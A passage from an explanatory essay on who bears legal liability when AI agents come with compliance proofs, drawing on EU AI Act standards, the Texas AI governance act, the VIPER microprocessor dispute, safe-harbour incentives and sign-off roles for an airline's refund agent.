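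An airline's refund agent probably isn't high-risk under the Act, but an agent that screens applications for cabin crew jobs probably would be. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products, according to EEAS's official announcement, *Artificial Intelligence*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists employment, education and access to essential services among the fields for stand-alone systems.

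The first harmonised standard became applicable before the rules it supports. Digital Policy Alert gives the date as 14 October 2026, when the Commission listed the standard. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for quality management systems, the procedures an AI provider uses to run its work. In its original wording, Article 40 ties the presumption of conformity for high-risk systems to technical requirements such as risk management and human oversight, while the duty to have a quality management system appears elsewhere in the Act. A strict reader could therefore doubt how far following the standard creates that presumption, although the Commission evidently thought it worth listing.

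Suppose the airline's hiring agent rejects every applicant with a gap of more than a year in their employment history, which excludes many parents and people who have been ill. A compliance proof shows that the agent applied the rule to everyone, and its provider has a quality management system that conforms to EN 18286. Neither fact makes the rule fair or lawful, and a rejected applicant could still sue for discrimination. The presumption of conformity extends only to what the standard covers, which is how the provider manages its work.

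The presumption protects a provider even if the standard itself is bad, at least until an authority disproves conformity, so it matters who writes the standard. A joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC drafts it, with experts from industry, academia and civil society. The Commission sends observers and reviews the result. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the consumer group ANEC took part from the beginning. Outsiders may still find it hard to see how the committee reaches its decisions. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, has raised this problem with the Commission. The European Commission's *Article 41* page explains that the Commission can instead write the specifications itself in some circumstances.

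### Texas and self-discovered violations

The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* protects a defendant from liability if it "discovers a violation" in one of four ways: through feedback, through testing, by following state guidelines, or through an internal review. An internal review counts only if the company substantially complies with a recognised framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Compliance with a framework matters only for this fourth route, so it does not protect a company by itself. *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill*, a summary by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, gives the same interpretation.

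A company that follows the framework but never looks for violations therefore gets no benefit from this clause, which makes the clause unusually favorable to policy review. But the clause doesn't explicitly require the company to discover the violation before the state does or to correct what it finds. A separate provision gives every company 60 days after the attorney general's notice to cure a violation. A company that cures a violation this way must also change its internal policies where necessary. Violations that a court considers incurable carry penalties of $80,000 to $200,000 each.

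Most careless policies would not break the Act, because its main prohibitions concern intent. A discriminatory effect alone isn't enough to show an intent to discriminate. Courts presume that a company used reasonable care unless the state shows otherwise. Private citizens can't sue under the Act, so the stranded passenger from the earlier example would have to rely on another law.

The Act also contains a true compliance defence. A federally insured bank satisfies the section on discrimination if it complies with all federal and state banking laws, even if those laws have gaps.

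| Rule the company followed | Who wrote it | Does following it protect the company if the rule was bad? |
|---|---|---|
| Its own policy | The company | No |
| Industry custom | The industry | Seldom, outside medicine |
| Precise military specification | The government, or a contractor with its approval | Yes, if the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew of |
| EU harmonised standard | Standards bodies, with Commission review | Against regulators, until they disprove conformity |
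| Framework recognised in Texas | NIST or another recognised body | Only for violations that the company discovers |
| Banking law in Texas | Legislators and bank regulators | Yes, under the Act's section on discrimination |

### VIPER and the word "proved"

A proof can also create liability if the people selling it overstate what it establishes. Britain's Ministry of Defence designed the VIPER microprocessor in the 1980s for uses like aircraft controls and nuclear shutdown systems, and around the end of 1987 it licensed Charter Technologies to exploit the chip commercially. Brock and Hunt (1991), in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, quote 1988 publicity that promised "a proof that the chip conforms" to its formal specification.

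The designers had described VIPER at four levels, from the instructions a programmer uses down to the logic gates. To justify the claim, someone had to prove each level correct against the one above, and the chain had gaps:

- Avra Cohn of Cambridge University proved the second level correct against the first. But both levels represented the arithmetic unit by the same symbol, so the proof never examined how the chip does arithmetic.
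- For the third level, Cohn completed two of the three planned stages.
- For the gates, the ministry relied on simulation with selected test cases.

The top-level specification was also incomplete. It omitted a safety feature that was supposed to stop VIPER if its memory failed to respond in time, and it never established that the addition instruction adds signed whole numbers correctly. In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, Cohn reported minor specification errors that had not reached the chips, and warned that advertising can easily omit a proof's assumptions.

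Cohn had delivered a critical report to the ministry in May 1988. Charter said it did not see the report until mid-1989. By July 1990 an Australian company, Teknis, was using VIPER in an A$12 million railway signalling project and threatening to sue both the ministry and Charter for misrepresentation, according to a *Computer Weekly* article reprinted in Windley (1990), *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*.

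In January 1991 the licensee, Charter, issued a writ against the ministry for negligent misrepresentation, alleging that nobody had proved the design and that Charter had therefore wasted its money and time. The ministry denied this and required Charter to put up £75,000 as security for legal costs. Charter stopped trading on 2 May and dropped the case, as *The Independent* reported in an article reprinted in RISKS Digest (1991), so no judge decided what "proved" had meant.

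The ministry had an arguable defence. The minister Kenneth Carlisle told Parliament that nobody had found an error in the design and that the ministry had verified it "by the best methods available" (Hansard, 1991). Cohn used "verification" to mean a complete chain of logical steps, whereas the ministry was also relying on simulation and careful argument. In *The fangs of the VIPER*, MacKenzie (1991) interpreted the dispute as a fundamental disagreement about what a proof is. But a customer who reads "proof" in a brochure can't be expected to know which meaning the seller intends. Charter, which had repeated the claim to its own customers, said that it had been misled too.

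Charter's complaint didn't depend on any chip failing, so a company that sells an agent as "proved compliant" could face a similar claim before the agent harms anyone. Under England's Misrepresentation Act 1967, a party whose false statement leads another to enter a contract must show it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. A seller could defend the statement "every refund in October satisfied these 24 formulas" much more easily than "our agent is proved safe".

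A member of Parliament had also asked whether the ministry would accept responsibility for deaths or injuries caused by design errors in its own systems. Carlisle replied that any such question would be dealt with "in the light of the relevant legal considerations", so nobody had agreed in advance to take responsibility for the chip.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from liability if it takes specified steps. Ohio has had one for data breaches since 2018. If a business's written security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, the business has a defence against tort claims that poor security led to a breach. A legislature could pass a similar law for companies whose agents come with compliance proofs.

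The case for doing so is that companies can't easily predict what a jury will call reasonable. A clear target gives them a reason to install controls they might otherwise put off, and a regulator can rerun a proof checker with much less work than it takes to investigate a company's habits. The controls also prevent some failures, as Reddy and colleagues' gates did. Small companies, which can't afford much legal advice, would probably gain the most from the certainty.

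The argument against a safe harbour is that it rewards whatever its drafters thought to measure. A company that can avoid liability by following its rules has less reason to ask whether they are good, and its engineers may spend their time on proofs that help in court. To see how the incentive changes in the earlier example, suppose the airline would normally pay for all the harm a flaw causes, a compliance proof defeats 80% of claims by value, and a token review costs $5,000 and finds nothing. The table shows the airline's expected total cost.

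| Legal rule | No review | Token review | Thorough review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proof is no defence | $200,000 | $205,000 | $130,000 |
| A proof is a defence | $40,000 | $45,000 | $66,000 |
| A proof is a defence only after some review | $200,000 | $45,000 | $66,000 |
| A proof is a defence only after a thorough review | $200,000 | $205,000 | $66,000 |

Without a safe harbour, the airline saves money by reviewing its policy thoroughly. With a simple safe harbour, it does best by not reviewing at all, and customers' expected losses rise from $80,000 to $200,000. If the safe harbour requires only "a review", the airline buys the cheapest one. Requiring a thorough review works, but somebody has to tell a thorough review from a token one, which brings back some of the uncertainty that the safe harbour was meant to remove.

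Courts wouldn't have to identify most token reviews to make them cost more than thorough ones. If courts identify a fraction *r* of token reviews and deny those airlines the defence, a token review costs $45,000 + $160,000 × *r*. That exceeds the $66,000 cost of a thorough review once *r* is above about 13%. This figure depends on invented numbers and assumes that courts always recognise a thorough review. The calculation also leaves out reputation, which gives companies a reason to avoid harming customers whatever the law says.

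A safe harbour for agents should therefore depend on evidence that someone tested the policy. It could also adopt *Boyle*'s third condition and deny protection to a company that knew of a flaw and said nothing.

### Four signatures for one agent

However the law develops, an airline can decide before deployment who will be responsible for what. Suppose its agent handles flight changes, refunds and compensation, and a monitor produces a compliance proof for every case. Four people sign before the agent goes live.

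| Sign-off | Who signs | What the signature states |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Head of fares, who is the policy owner | The rules serve their stated purposes, and these are the harms the airline accepts |
| Formalisation | Lead analyst | Each formula matches its clause, and these clauses have no formula |
| Enforcement | Head of engineering | Every tool call passes through the monitor, and these are the trusted base and the unchecked inputs |
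| Outcomes | Head of customer care | Staff read complaints and a sample of compliant cases, and I can suspend any clause |

The head of engineering should also approve anything the airline publishes about the proofs. VIPER's customers relied on publicity that overstated the evidence, and the head of engineering, who signs for enforcement, knows what the proofs don't cover.

Each of the following cases does harm even though the compliance proof is valid.

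| What went wrong | Who answers for it | What would count in that person's favour |
|---|---|---|
| The delay clause pays only passengers who also ask to change or cancel | Head of fares | Tests that included a passenger who only complained, and a written reason for refusing |
| The formula accepts $50 or $100 for a delay, and the agent pays the wrong amount | Lead analyst | A clause-by-clause comparison, with wrong amounts among the examples |
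| The database lists a late flight as on time, so the agent refuses to pay | Head of engineering | A warning in the sign-off that nobody had checked the flight times |
| Forty passengers complain about the clause before anyone acts | Head of customer care | Evidence of having passed on the early complaints, in which case the head of fares answers for the delay |

The stranded passenger's complaint belongs in the first row. The airline should pay whatever it owes before its managers argue about fault, because the passenger's claim is against the company. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to compensate a customer whom the chatbot had misinformed about fares.

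The head of customer care then sends the case to the head of fares, who has to explain the clause. If the airline knowingly excluded such passengers, the head of fares defends that choice. If nobody had thought of them, the head of fares answers for the oversight and changes the clause. The head of engineering is not at fault, since the monitor worked correctly and its data was correct. Neither is the lead analyst, unless they noticed the odd wording and didn't mention it. The clerk who closed the complaint could not override the clause and answers only for failing to report it, if reporting it was part of the job.

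Dividing the work this way risks the diffusion of responsibility described earlier, so the head of fares, as the policy owner, should also answer for any harm that fits none of the rows. That is fair only if the head of fares can rewrite the clause, delay the launch and pay for testing, because otherwise they would take the blame without the power to prevent the harm.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the EU's code requires makers of general-purpose AI models to assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The code doesn't bind an airline that only uses an agent, but the airline could borrow the two roles missing from its own list, oversight and assurance. Its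 board would oversee the four signatories, and an internal auditor would check that the work behind each signature was actually done.

If an outside company supplies the monitor, its contract will probably say that the airline is responsible for the policy. That is reasonable, but the supplier may see the same loophole at several airlines before any of them notices, so the airline should ask for a clause requiring the supplier to report policy flaws it discovers.

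A small company may not have four people available to sign. One engineer could sign for both formalisation and enforcement, though this would reduce independence somewhat. Different people should still sign for the policy and the outcomes.
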